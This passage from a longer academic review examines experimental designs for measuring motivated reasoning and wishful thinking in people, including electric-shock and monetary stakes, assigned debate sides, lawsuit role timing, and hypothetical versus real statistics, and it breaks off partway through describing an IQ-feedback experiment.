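Using the median removes any tendency to favour the message that agrees with a person's own estimate, because both messages agree with it equally. But a message can still agree with a broader belief. Dana thinks murders rose under Obama, and "greater than 56" fits that belief better than "less than 56". She might find the first message more credible even if she didn't care who was president.

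The questions about pleasant news offer some evidence on this point. If fitting a person's broad outlook were enough to make news more trusted, people whose guesses were too optimistic should have trusted good news more than pessimists did. Thaler reports that, on the non-political topics, optimists trusted good news 0.7 points less than bad news and pessimists 0.8 points less. This only partly resolves the worry, because few people have as firm a view of infant mortality as partisans have of crime.

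### What the design can be used for

The question must have a numerical answer that the experimenter knows, on a scale fine enough that people rarely guess it exactly. The participant must also be able to state a stable median, and an experimenter would need to establish separately that a language model can do this.

The experimenter also has to predict which answer each person wants. A null result can result from a wrong prediction, a weak motive or people's resistance to the motive. Thaler's model can't separate the strength of a motive from a person's susceptibility to it. The design also misses a motive that makes people respond less to all news, like the one Mobius and colleagues proposed for students protecting their confidence.

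People seldom receive a message that contains only the word "greater" or "less" from a source that is either always right or always wrong. Real news usually carries some information, which limits how far people can believe what they want to. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, used more realistic material in Austria, Germany and the UK. Participants judged news items on subjects such as immigration and climate change, then saw a report on each item that was informative but sometimes wrong. When the report contradicted their answer, they were less likely to give it up if it suited their views. However, they may also have had better reasons for believing those answers in the first place, an ambiguity that the median design removes.

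Recent experiments have also varied what people know about a source. In one by Avtar and Ballyk (2026), described in Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants judged which of two sources had sent them news about themselves. Their judgements leaned in the flattering direction, especially when knowing the source mattered more for working out the truth. In an experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025), people updated asymmetrically about themselves when they knew how accurate the feedback was, but not when its accuracy was ambiguous. The first experiment measured trust in a source, and the second measured beliefs about oneself. A motive may not affect both to the same degree, so a researcher using Thaler's design should collect second guesses as well as judgements of trust.

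## Assigning the motive at random

Thaler had to predict which answer each participant would want, and partisans who want an answer usually hold beliefs consistent with it. An experimenter can avoid both problems by tossing a coin to decide which answer will benefit each participant. People who hope for one answer will then have the same prior beliefs, on average, as people who hope for the other, so any systematic difference in their later beliefs comes from which answer benefits them.

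Suppose a wish multiplies the odds by M in one group and divides them by M in the other. In logarithms, the average belief in each group is

log prior odds + log likelihood ratio ± log M

The coin toss makes the first two terms equal on average across the groups, so the groups differ on average by 2 log M. If M is 1.1, people who would otherwise be undecided end up at 52% in one group and 48% in the other. The experimenter doesn't need to know how strong the evidence is or what a Bayesian would conclude from it. Nor does the experimenter need to correct for distrust of the source, because it affects both groups alike.

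After a coin toss assigns the motive, the experimenter still has to keep everything else the same for both groups. Both need the same evidence and must give it the same attention. In a study by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants who played the plaintiff in a lawsuit predicted a larger award than those who played the defendant. As Mayraz points out in *Wishful Thinking* (2011), they may have concentrated on their own side's arguments while preparing and based their predictions on what they remembered best. Knowing the answer must also be equally useful to both groups. If people could escape a danger by reporting it, those who faced it would sensibly report it at the slightest sign. Finally, both groups must be offered the same payment for accuracy and value it equally.

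### A blurred pattern and an electric shock

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, meet most of these conditions with a simple task. Sixty people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it leaned left or right. In some blocks of trials a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The experimenters set the shock's strength so that each person rated it 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale. The safe tilt never led to a shock, and participants' answers had no effect on whether they were shocked.

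Each person did 216 trials and reported how confident they were in each answer. The experimenters paid for these reports by the matching method, with a prize of €1 or €20.

Participants recognised 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Since half the patterns were dangerous, they must have answered "safe" about 52% of the time. Their confidence reports also leaned towards "safe", with an average reported chance of 48.6% that the pattern was dangerous. Bayesians, like the drivers in the earlier example, would average 50%.

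The lean depended heavily on how hard the pattern was to see. The gap between safe and dangerous patterns was about 2.5 points for easy and medium tilts and about 8 points for the hardest, and only the gap for the hardest tilts was statistically clear. This result fits Kunda's claim that people need a defensible case for the conclusion they want, though people can't do much reasoning about a patch of stripes.

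Engelmann and colleagues then replaced the shocks with money and ran the experiment online. The table gives their estimates of the accuracy gap. A positive number means people were less accurate on the patterns they had reason to dislike.

| Experiment | Participants | Stake | Task | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one patch | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one patch | 16.5 |
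| 3 | 426 | Loss of £1 | Overall tilt of eight patches | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Loss of £1 | Whether more of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Loss of £0.50 | Tilt of one patch | about 14 |
| 5, gain version | 300 | Gain of £0.50 | Tilt of one patch | about −5 |

In each of the first four experiments, the gap was larger for harder patterns. It was not clearly larger when people stood to lose £5 instead of £0.10, although they reported more anxiety about the larger loss. Unlike the Danish students' lean towards good news, this lean also seems to be a fairly stable trait. A person's gap in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their gap in the other half.

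### Did people believe their answers?

A participant might see that a pattern is probably dangerous and press the "safe" key anyway, because it feels better or because the experimenter seems to expect it. This would also happen more often with hard patterns, where a wrong answer costs little on average. The size of the bonus helps to rule it out. Suppose pressing "safe" is worth v to a participant, and a correct answer is worth B. They will press "safe" unless their belief that the pattern is dangerous exceeds

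1/2 + v/(2B)

In the second experiment, half the trials carried an £8 bonus and half a £0.10 bonus, and one trial of each kind was picked at random for payment. With up to 48 trials of each kind, a correct answer was worth about 17 pence when the bonus was large and 0.2 pence when it was small. If pressing "safe" is itself worth a tenth of a penny to participants, they should press it until they are about 74% sure it is wrong when the bonus is small, but only until they are 50.3% sure when it is large. The large bonus should therefore have nearly eliminated the gap, but the gap was 17.0 points with the large bonus and 16.6 with the small one.

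This argument holds only if participants noticed the bonus. They seem to have noticed it, since they took slightly longer over high-bonus trials and reported concentrating harder. An £8 bonus would outweigh a mild wish to please the experimenter, though a very strong wish could still affect the answers.

The same result counts against a popular theory of self-deception, in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against the consequences of being wrong. Engelmann and colleagues had used such a model to predict that a larger bonus would reduce the gap, but it did not in the first three experiments. They suggest that self-deception is closer to an automatic process, limited mainly by how clear the evidence is.

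In the dot task, people could make the evidence clearer by counting the dots, since they had up to 40 seconds to look. Raising the bonus from £0.05 to £10 improved accuracy by about 1.6 points. It also reduced the gap among the 38% of participants who said they sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reduction was too small to detect over the whole sample and people chose whether to count. It may explain why paying for accuracy reduces partisan gaps in some studies and has no effect in others. Money can help when people are able to find out more, which they can't do by looking again if the patch of dots has already disappeared from the screen.

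### Stress, caution and confusion

Fear might simply make people perform worse, which would lower accuracy on dangerous patterns without raising it on safe ones. Engelmann and colleagues checked this with neutral trials in which participants could lose nothing. Accuracy on these trials fell between accuracy on safe and on dangerous patterns, as expected if wishful thinking improves accuracy when the truth is pleasant and reduces it when the truth is unpleasant. In the dot task, neutral accuracy almost equalled the average of the other two. In the second experiment it was 2.7 points higher than the average, so stress may have slightly reduced accuracy there.

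Unequal effort is harder to exclude in the dot task. Participants may stop looking if their first impression is "safe" but check again if it is "dangerous". The wish would still have caused the error, but by changing how much evidence people collected instead of how they interpreted it. The flashed patches avoid this problem because everyone saw them for the same length of time.

Caution works against wishful thinking. People who fear a threat may report it on weak evidence, which would make them better at recognising dangerous patterns. The measured gap is therefore the effect of wishful thinking minus the effect of any caution. Engelmann and colleagues found smaller gaps among people who described themselves as expecting the worst, though this was statistically clear only after they excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult. An experiment might therefore find no gap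 because wishful thinking and caution cancel each other out.

Some participants may also have misunderstood the set-up and thought their answers could cause a loss, which would be a good reason to say "safe". At the end of the second, third and fourth experiments, 81% correctly said that only the pattern mattered, and their average gap was 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the rest (p = .37). Others may have confused a dangerous pattern with an actual shock. Shocks followed only about one trial in six, and someone who took this as the share of dangerous patterns would lean towards "safe" even without wishful thinking. But in the fifth experiment every loss pattern led to a loss, and participants still leaned towards "safe" by about 14 points.

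A real change in belief might even be compatible with Bayes' rule. *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* (Borghi and Shankar, 2025) describes five experiments in which Melnikoff and Strohminger found that "affective prediction errors" (roughly, feeling better or worse than expected) drive wishful updating. They propose that people treat these feelings as hidden information. On this view, a stake changes belief by supplying an extra signal, much like the one in Thaler's model, and the reasoner's mistake, if it is one, is to count a feeling as evidence.

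### Farmers, bakers and the missing effect of gains

Experimenters had assigned financial stakes for years before this, with mixed results. Mayraz showed price charts to 145 Oxford students and asked them to predict the price of wheat at a later date, which would be between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price exceeded £4,000, and "Bakers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. Both groups also received a bonus for accurate predictions. Payment was based on one of 12 charts, chosen at random.

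Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did (standard error £123). That is a modest gap, under 4% of the range. It was £635 on the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 on the others. This fits Mayraz's model, in which a wish reweights each possible price by how much the person would earn from it. If beliefs are bell-shaped, the result is

shift in forecast = strength of the wish × stake × variance of the belief

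The variance appears here for the same reason as in Little's model of the loyal voter, where the distortion also shrinks as uncertainty falls. The accuracy bonus does not appear. In a rival model by Brunnermeier and Parker, people choose how optimistic to be by weighing pleasant anticipation against lost earnings, so a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. Mayraz estimated the gap at about £300 with a maximum bonus of £1, £570 with £2 and £650 with £5. The apparent increase could be due to chance (p = .40), but the data are inconsistent with the predicted fall (p = .014).

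Hedging cannot explain the gap, because it would lead Farmers to predict lower prices than they believed and Bakers to predict higher ones. Thirteen students admitted to shading their predictions, and Mayraz left them out of the main estimate. Including them lowers the gap to £390. The gap was larger among students who were more confident in their predictions, so it probably does not come from students who thought the task hopeless and just wrote down an attractive number.

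The evidence is weaker than a p-value of .0002 would normally indicate. Mayraz assigned roles to whole sessions, six of Farmers and six of Bakers, but calculated the uncertainty as if each student had been assigned separately. Any difference between sessions, such as a question someone asked during the instructions, would make the true uncertainty larger than the calculated one.

Later attempts mostly failed to find the effect. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez repeated the Farmers and Bakers design and found a lean towards pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron found none. A meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that wishes affected people's predictions of outcomes but not the probabilities or confidence they reported.

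Nearly all of these studies offered people something to gain. In their fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues compared losses with gains. The first group began with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one tilt appeared, while the second gained £0.50 whenever the other tilt appeared. Both groups could earn the same amounts, yet the first had a gap of about 14 points in the wishful direction and the second a gap of about 5 points in the pessimistic direction.

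Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people in the gain version were hedging by betting on the pattern that would not pay them. This explanation fits the finding that pessimism was weaker among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. But the sums were too small to make hedging worthwhile. If satisfaction grows with the square root of total earnings, an extra £0.50 on top of £8 makes the accuracy bonus only about 3% less valuable, so only someone almost exactly undecided between the patterns should change their answer. If people did hedge, they were following a rule of thumb. They may also have been protecting themselves from disappointment.

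The simplest reading of these results is that the threat of a loss or pain biases judgement of unclear evidence, while the prospect of a modest gain usually doesn't. Mayraz's positive result doesn't fit this reading, since both roles could only gain, but a replication failed, so it is reasonable to give the result little weight. The evidence for losses is much stronger, with several preregistered experiments and three different tasks, but it comes from one research team.

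### Debaters who come to believe their side

Lawyers and politicians also want to reach certain conclusions because they have to defend them. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. The 473 debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then, just before the debate, estimated the probability that certain statements were true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

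Before the assignment, the two sides had the same average beliefs. Afterwards, debaters arguing for the motion gave 7.2 points more probability to facts that helped it than debaters arguing against it did (standard error 1.1). They also gave the proposing side a 5.9-point higher chance of winning most of the parallel debates on the same motion. This excluded their own debate, so the difference was not just confidence in their speaking. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate and a small one after it.

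Schwardmann and colleagues used the binarized scoring rule to pay debaters for their belief reports. At the two online competitions, the prize was either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 with the small prize to 5.0 with the large one. This drop could be due to chance, but it is too large to dismiss. Some of the debaters' stated confidence may therefore have reflected loyalty to their role.

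In this experiment, the two groups differ in evidence as well as motive, because debaters spend 15 minutes looking for arguments on their assigned side before they report their beliefs. Someone with no preference who had read only one side's notes might also lean that way, particularly if they forgot to allow for the missing arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues find that this one-sided preparation explains part of the effect.

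Debaters hear the other side's arguments during the debate, and afterwards they could list more of them (3.5 on average at the online competitions, up from 2.8). Yet the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides was still 5.1 points, and the gap in confidence was 7.9. If the sides had differed only in which arguments they had heard, they should have ended up closer together. But each debater had spent the hour defending one side, so the two sides' arguments did not get equal attention. Varying when people learn which side they are on would better separate the effect of wanting that side to be right from the effect of searching for arguments.

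The effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation for factual beliefs and confidence, much smaller than in most laboratory studies of the same phenomenon. An experimenter who collects one answer per person would need about 250 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The effects also vary greatly by topic. Factual beliefs about using private military companies against terrorism moved more than three times as far as the average, so an experimenter who studied a single motion could easily conclude that self-persuasion is very strong or absent.

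### Mistakes that serve as excuses

Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Motivated Errors*, study choices instead of stated beliefs, and they remove a motive to see which mistakes disappear. In one task, people chose between money for themselves and a list of amounts that would go to charity. Adding a zero to the list left its total unchanged but made people about 6 percentage points less likely to choose the charity's money. When both options went to charity, so that nobody had a selfish reason to be confused, the extra zero had almost no effect.

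Participants can presumably add zero, so they may have used the longer list as an excuse without being confused by it. An experimenter could test this by paying them to state the total. If they state it correctly and still choose as though it were smaller, the motive has affected their behaviour but not their belief.

Another version of *Motivated Errors*, covering 5,432 participants, describes similar results for correlation neglect (counting repeated information as if it were independent) and anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just seen). Selfish motives made these errors worse in some cases and reduced them in others. Comparing people who have a motive with a neutral control group still measures the total effect of the motive. But because the motive can change the size of the ordinary error, researchers can't assume that this error is the same in both groups and that the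 wish is simply added to it.

Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every reported result from the original data and code. They could not fully test the results' robustness because essential participant-level data were missing.

### From an afternoon's stake to a lifelong one

A stake that lasts eight seconds is a poor substitute for the motives of someone who has voted for one party all their life. Random assignment establishes that wanting something to be true can change what people believe, and it shows some of the conditions under which this happens, such as unclear evidence. It cannot show how much of an existing disagreement between Democrats and Republicans comes from such motives, because their beliefs, friends and newspapers were not randomly assigned.

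The debating study allows a rough comparison between the effects of political outlook and an assigned side, since it measures both in the same people. Debaters assigned to argue for a motion 15 minutes earlier gave 7.2 points more probability to facts that supported it, compared with 4.6 points more for debaters whose politics matched the motion. But most of the debaters leaned left and many of the motions did not divide left from right, so the effect of politics would probably be larger in the general population. That effect also combines the influence of wishes with that of honestly held beliefs, while the effect of the assigned side does not.

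After the debate, the political difference in factual beliefs had shrunk to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically clear, while the difference between the assigned sides persisted. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people keep having to defend their side, and many debaters were arguing against their own politics. If this is right, a laboratory stake could understate the effect of lifelong motives, which people have reason to defend every week. It could also overstate that effect, because someone with years to consider a question can look for clearer evidence, and the dot counters were less biased when they looked for it.

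People outside the laboratory occasionally receive a lasting stake by chance. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study by Di Tella and colleagues of squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land through a process close to random. Those who received title became more favourable to free markets. Ownership gave them a reason to like markets, but they had also learned from years of owning property, so the two groups no longer had the same evidence.

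## Changing the order of the evidence, or making it hypothetical

The land titles gave people a new motive and new evidence together. An experimenter can separate the two by giving everyone the same evidence and varying only whether they acquire the motive before or after they see it. Another method is to ask some people how they would respond if they learned a fact, tell other people the fact, and compare the first group's predictions with the second group's responses. Experimenters don't need to know how strong the evidence is to make either comparison, so they can use real political arguments and statistics.

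### Why order should not matter

Someone who reads two pieces of evidence should multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, and the product is the same in either order. This holds even if one piece changes the meaning of the other, as Little and Nunnari show with an example much like this one. An undecided voter gets a leaflet supporting a ballot measure. Its author is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or someone who picked a side at random. A voter who reads the leaflet first becomes 75% confident that the measure is good, then moves to 100% on learning that the author is the expert, or back to 50% on learning that the author picked at random. A voter who learns about the author first stays at 50% until reading the leaflet, and then ends at the same 100% or 50%.

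In Little and Nunnari's model, a motive makes people more likely to ignore unwelcome evidence, but only if they know it is unwelcome when they see it. Suppose people who start at 50% read one argument for a policy, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and one against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If those who want to support the policy ignore the opposing argument 30% of the time, they will end at 57.5% on average (70% of them at 50%, and 30% at 75%). People with the opposite motive, who ignore the supporting argument equally often, will average 42.5%. If both groups learn which side they are on only after reading, everyone will end at 50%.

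The last step assumes that people do not reinterpret what they have already read. The test also misses some motives. A wish that multiplies the odds by M once, whenever it arrives, has the same effect in either order, and so does a wish already in the prior, like Carla's. An order effect therefore suggests that a motive changed how people took in the evidence, but people may have a motive even when there is no order effect.

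### A lawsuit with roles assigned early or late

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, used this idea to study why people fail to settle lawsuits. Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describe the procedure. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They predicted what a judge had awarded and said what settlement they considered fair. They earned a $1 bonus if their prediction was within $5,000 of the award. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and delay cost both of them money. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

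Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the testimony. Others learned it after making their predictions, just before negotiating. The pairs who learned their roles early more often failed to settle.

The late group predicted the award before they had any role, so their predictions show only how people judge the case without a motive. The settlement rate is a better test of whether the order matters, because by the time they negotiated, both groups had the same evidence and the same roles. But the late group had already written down a neutral estimate, which may have restrained them in the negotiation. People who knew their roles while reading could also have used the time to plan a tougher negotiation, without deceiving themselves about what the judge would award.

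The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning the roles early again reduced settlements, but by much less than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the replication favoured no effect. They nevertheless consider the replication successful, and report that participants' self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. In the original procedure, participants rated the arguments only after negotiating, when a failed negotiation might already have strengthened their opinions.

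Other work on the same case supports the idea that people neglect evidence against their own side. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked some of their 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. On average, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by $21,783 without this exercise and by $4,676 with it. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

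The instructions also warned plaintiffs that they tend to expect too much and defendants that they tend to expect too little, so some students may have adjusted their answers to match what the experimenters seemed to want. But Babcock and colleagues report that telling disputants about the bias had no effect in their earlier research. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from their own and their coauthors' experiments that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. In simulated labour disputes, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, also found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were more self-serving when they had background information about the dispute, apparently because both sides had more information to interpret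 selectively.

### Party endorsements: no order effect

Little and Nunnari's first study applied the order test to party loyalty. They recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans online and asked them about six real ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Participants read a neutral description of each measure and gave the probability that they would vote for it. They then saw a short reason for or against it and a list of politicians who had taken sides, in random order, and gave the probability again.

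Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the experimenters could show one participant two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and show another the reverse, without deceiving anyone.

The study reproduced several results that researchers often attribute to motivated reasoning. Support was about 12 points higher when the participant's own party appeared to back the measure than when the other party did. A favourable reason raised support by only 5.5 points compared with an unfavourable one. Participants also rated the quality of reasons that agreed with their initial opinion about 10 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100. But voters who sincerely trust their party and their own judgement would also produce these results.

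The order test found no evidence of motivated reasoning. The effect of the endorsement was 0.8 points smaller when people saw it first (standard error 0.9), whereas motivated reasoning should have made it larger. Results were similar for a paid question about how many members of the participant's own party would support the measure. In a later memory test on phrases from the reasons, participants who had seen the endorsement first were no better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

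This result is less decisive than the small standard error suggests, because each participant read only one reason per measure. Among people who saw the reason first, support was about 4 points higher after a favourable reason than after an unfavourable one, so a typical reason moved people about 2 points up or down. Even if people who already knew the endorsement had ignored every unwelcome reason, the endorsement's effect would have grown by only about 2 points. The data rule out growth of more than about 1 point, which is evidence against people ignoring more than half of the unwelcome reasons, but not against a weaker bias.

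Recency could also hide a small bias. Little and Nunnari's main model assumes that people remember the endorsement equally well in either order. If the endorsement had 10% more influence when people saw it last, its effect in the late group would rise by 1.2 points, enough to cancel a moderate bias in the early group. The measures were also fairly neutral, so participants may not have cared much whether their party was right about them. Abortion or immigration would give people a stronger motive, but most already know where the parties stand on those issues, so an experimenter could not control when they found out.

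### Assigned arguments: a clear order effect

In the second study, another 1,500 people each considered three of the measures, without information about the parties. They read four short pieces of information about each measure and wrote an argument for or against it. The experimenters chose the side at random and paid a bonus if the argument was more persuasive than another participant's. Some participants learned their side before reading and others afterwards, unlike in Schwardmann and colleagues' study of debaters.

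The table shows how each group's final support for the measure differed from that of people who argued against it and learned their side late. The differences are in percentage points and are adjusted for each person's initial opinion.

| When people learned their side | Argued against | Argued for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the information | 0 | +7.1 | 7.1 |
| Before the information | −3.4 | +8.4 | 11.8 |

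Being assigned to argue for a measure raised support for it by about 7 points among people who learned their side after reading the evidence, and by nearly 12 points among those who learned it before. The order effect is the difference, 4.7 points (standard error 1.3). It was about half as large, but still statistically clear, on a paid question about how other people would vote. Biased reading cannot explain the 7-point increase in the first group, because they did not yet know their side when they read. They may have persuaded themselves while writing, or reported an opinion that matched what they had just written.

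#### Did people read selectively?

Little and Nunnari had planned to test for selective reading with a memory test. If people pay more attention to information that helps their side, they should remember more of it when they know their side in advance. This advantage was 1.7 percentage points in correct answers (standard error 1.3), too small to distinguish from chance. But a memory test can miss the bias, since someone can remember an argument and still give it little weight.

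Two analyses that the experimenters had not specified in advance provide better evidence. Participants gave their opinions after each piece of information. Between the first piece and the fourth, those who knew they would argue for a measure moved about 2 points towards it relative to those who knew they would argue against it (p = .018). Both groups had only read and reported their opinions in this period, so selective reading probably explains a little under half of the order effect.

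The other analysis used a language model to judge which pieces of information appeared in the arguments people wrote. People used more of the information that helped their side, and this preference was 1.8 percentage points stronger when they had known their side while reading (p = .005). That suggests they had noticed the useful material, but people can collect material for an argument without believing it.

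The rest of the order effect arose because people who learned their side early moved towards it twice, once when they heard it and again when they wrote their argument. People who learned late heard their side and wrote the argument in one step, but they did not move twice as far. The early group also reported their opinion five times while knowing their side, and the late group only once. This gave people in the early group who felt they ought to agree with their side more chances to say so, and perhaps a growing wish to be consistent. An experimenter could check this by asking a randomly chosen group for their opinion only at the beginning and the end.

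#### Does arguing matter more than party?

Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing activates motivated reasoning more than partisanship does. They speculate that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

This comparison is also weakened because the second study gave people four pieces of information to be selective about, while the first gave them only one. In the second study, replacing four unfavourable pieces with four favourable ones raised support by about 10 points, so each piece moved people by about 1.3 points up or down. If people who knew their side had ignored all the unwelcome information after the first piece, the two sides would have moved apart by about 4 points. They moved apart by 2, as though people had ignored half of it. The same selectivity in the first study would have added about 1 point to the effect of the endorsement, which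 is about the largest increase consistent with its data. This calculation is rough, but it means that party loyalty may have produced nearly as much bias as arguing did. A fairer comparison would use the same four pieces of information in both studies.

Other experiments suggest that the type of decision matters too. Little and Nunnari cite studies by Gneezy and colleagues and by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia in which incentives had a larger effect when people learned about them before seeing other information. They also cite a study of a consumption choice by Pace and colleagues, which found no similar order effect.

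### Other causes of an order effect

People who are not Bayesian can be sensitive to the order of evidence without wanting any particular conclusion. They tend to remember the first and last items better than those in the middle. They also understand information better when they know what it is for. In a 1972 experiment by Bransford and Johnson, people remembered vague sentences about sorting things into groups better if they were told beforehand that the subject was laundry. Knowing which side one will argue might help in the same way, by making relevant facts easier to recognise.

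Confirmation bias could also cause an order effect. If an endorsement raises someone's opinion of a measure, they may then discount a reason against it because it conflicts with their new belief. An order effect in the endorsement study would therefore have been ambiguous. This is less of a problem when the experimenter assigns sides at random, because being told to argue for a measure is no evidence that the measure is good.

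The harder problem with assigned sides is that people who know they must write an argument have a practical reason to look for material that supports it. They may end up with a one-sided view because of where they looked, even if they never wanted the measure to be good. Little and Nunnari report that Zhang and Rand (2025) found that paying people to attend to certain information had a similar effect to giving them a position to defend. Whether this counts as motivated reasoning depends on the definition. A goal other than accuracy has changed how people process the evidence, but that goal is to write a good argument and may have nothing to do with reaching a pleasant belief.

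An experimenter could separate the effect of attention from the effect of having to defend a position by adding a group of participants who must collect the best points for one side and pass them to someone else. This group would have the same reason as the arguers to look for those points but would not have to argue for the position themselves. If their opinions shifted as much as the arguers' did, attention alone could explain the order effect.

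### Asking people how they would respond

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, handle evidence of unknown strength differently, by asking people how much it would change their minds. They surveyed 2,000 Americans about nine issues, including climate change, gun control, taxes on the rich and racial bias in policing. Each person answered questions on five of the nine.

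For each issue, participants guessed a statistic, such as how many of the past 20 years were among the hottest on record according to NASA. The survey then assigned them at random to one of three groups. The control group gave their opinion on a related question, such as whether climate change is happening. The information group learned the true figure (19 years in this example) before giving their opinion. The hypothetical group considered three possible figures, including the true one, and said what their opinion would be if they learned that each was correct.

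People in the hypothetical group said the true figure would change their opinions noticeably, but people who actually learned the figure gave about the same opinions as the control group. This gap between imagined and real responses came mostly from facts that did not suit the person's politics. The gap was statistically significant for five of the nine issues, even though each issue was tested on only a fraction of the sample.

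If people judge an imagined fact as they would a real one, both groups apply the same likelihood ratio to the same average prior. Any difference between their judgments must then come from something that happens only when the fact is real, and a directional motive is an obvious candidate. The argument depends on the assumption that people judge imagined and real facts alike, which can be questioned for several reasons.

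#### Doubt about the real figure

People answering a hypothetical question are supposed to take the fact as true, but people who read a real fact can doubt it. Suppose someone who gives a claim a 50% chance would move to 75% if a certain statistic were correct. They then see the statistic in a survey, but think there is a 40% chance that it is wrong and so gives them no reason to change their mind. They should move only to 65%. The 10-point gap between their hypothetical and real responses would look like motivated reasoning.

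Lilley and Wheaton reduced this problem by referring to NASA throughout. Participants guessed what NASA reports, and both the real and imagined figures were described as NASA's, so distrust of NASA should affect both groups equally. Participants could still doubt that the survey was quoting NASA correctly.

Such doubt could also explain why the gap was larger for unwelcome facts. Lilley and Wheaton classified a fact as favourable to the side whose typical guess was closer to it. Unwelcome facts were therefore also more surprising, and so easier to doubt, as in outcome switching. Showing participants the source, or asking them afterwards how likely the figure is to be correct, would reveal how much they doubted it, although what they wish were true could also influence their answer.

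#### Wanting to seem open-minded

People may also exaggerate when they answer the hypothetical question. Lilley and Wheaton themselves suggest that people like to think they are open-minded and say they would change their views, as long as this doesn't conflict too much with their political identity. The gap could then come from an exaggerated prediction instead of a distorted response to the real fact. Suppose a fact is only weakly relevant to an opinion and should move it by 0.1 points on the five-point scale. People who say it would move them by 0.4, but actually move by 0.1, have judged the evidence correctly after overestimating how much they would change their views.

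The format may have encouraged such claims. People in the hypothetical group saw three different figures in turn and gave an opinion on each. They may have varied their answers to avoid looking stubborn, or because they assumed that different answers were expected. People in the information group saw only one figure. Lilley and Wheaton could have removed this difference by showing each person in the hypothetical group a single figure.

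Exaggeration might also be greater for unwelcome facts, since agreeing to be persuaded by an opponent's evidence looks more open-minded than accepting evidence for one's own side. Neutral issues would help measure the ordinary gap between what people say they would think and what they do think. Lilley and Wheaton classed eight of their nine facts as favouring the left or the right. Only the ninth, about the Olympics, had no such label, and one issue is too few for a reliable control.

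The method can also miss motivated reasoning. A partisan who sees where a hypothetical question is leading can say that the fact would make no difference. Lilley and Wheaton do not count people who give this answer as motivated reasoners, because some facts really are irrelevant to some opinions. But people might call a fact irrelevant because they dislike its implications.

#### Holding people to their answers

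At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the hypothetical group which figure was true and asked for their real opinions on two related questions, one of which they had already answered hypothetically. For example, someone might first say how a statistic about police shootings would affect their view of whether the police are racist, and later be asked for their real views on that and on police funding. On the question participants had already answered, their real opinions came close to their hypothetical ones. On the new question, the gap was almost as large as in the information group.

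Lilley and Wheaton see this as a narrow way to reduce motivated reasoning. The simplest explanation is that people wanted to be consistent with an answer they had just given. If they had judged the evidence more fairly, at least some of the change should have carried over to the closely related question. A week later, the gap had grown on the first question too, but was still smaller than on the second. The late group in the lawsuit experiment may have felt a similar pressure, because they had written down their predictions before learning their roles.

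### Real and imagined IQ results

Kozakiewicz compared real and imagined evidence in a setting where Bayes' rule gives a definite answer. Participants in Bonn took an IQ test and divided 100 points among ten ranks to show where they thought their score fell, with rank 1 the best. They then learned that Box 1 held ten balls numbered from 1 to 10, and that every ball in Box 2 carried their own rank. A computer chose a box at random, drew a ball and showed its number. Participants reported the chance that the ball came from Box 2, which would mean the number was their true rank.

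If a person gives probability p to the rank on the ball, the correct answer is

chance of Box 2 = p / (p + 0.1)

Someone who thinks they have a 30% chance of being in rank 2, and sees a 2, should therefore answer 75%. The instructions explained this calculation with an example.

The control group took the same test but answered before the computer drew a ball. They gave an answer for each of the ten possible numbers, knowing that their answer for the number drawn would count for payment.

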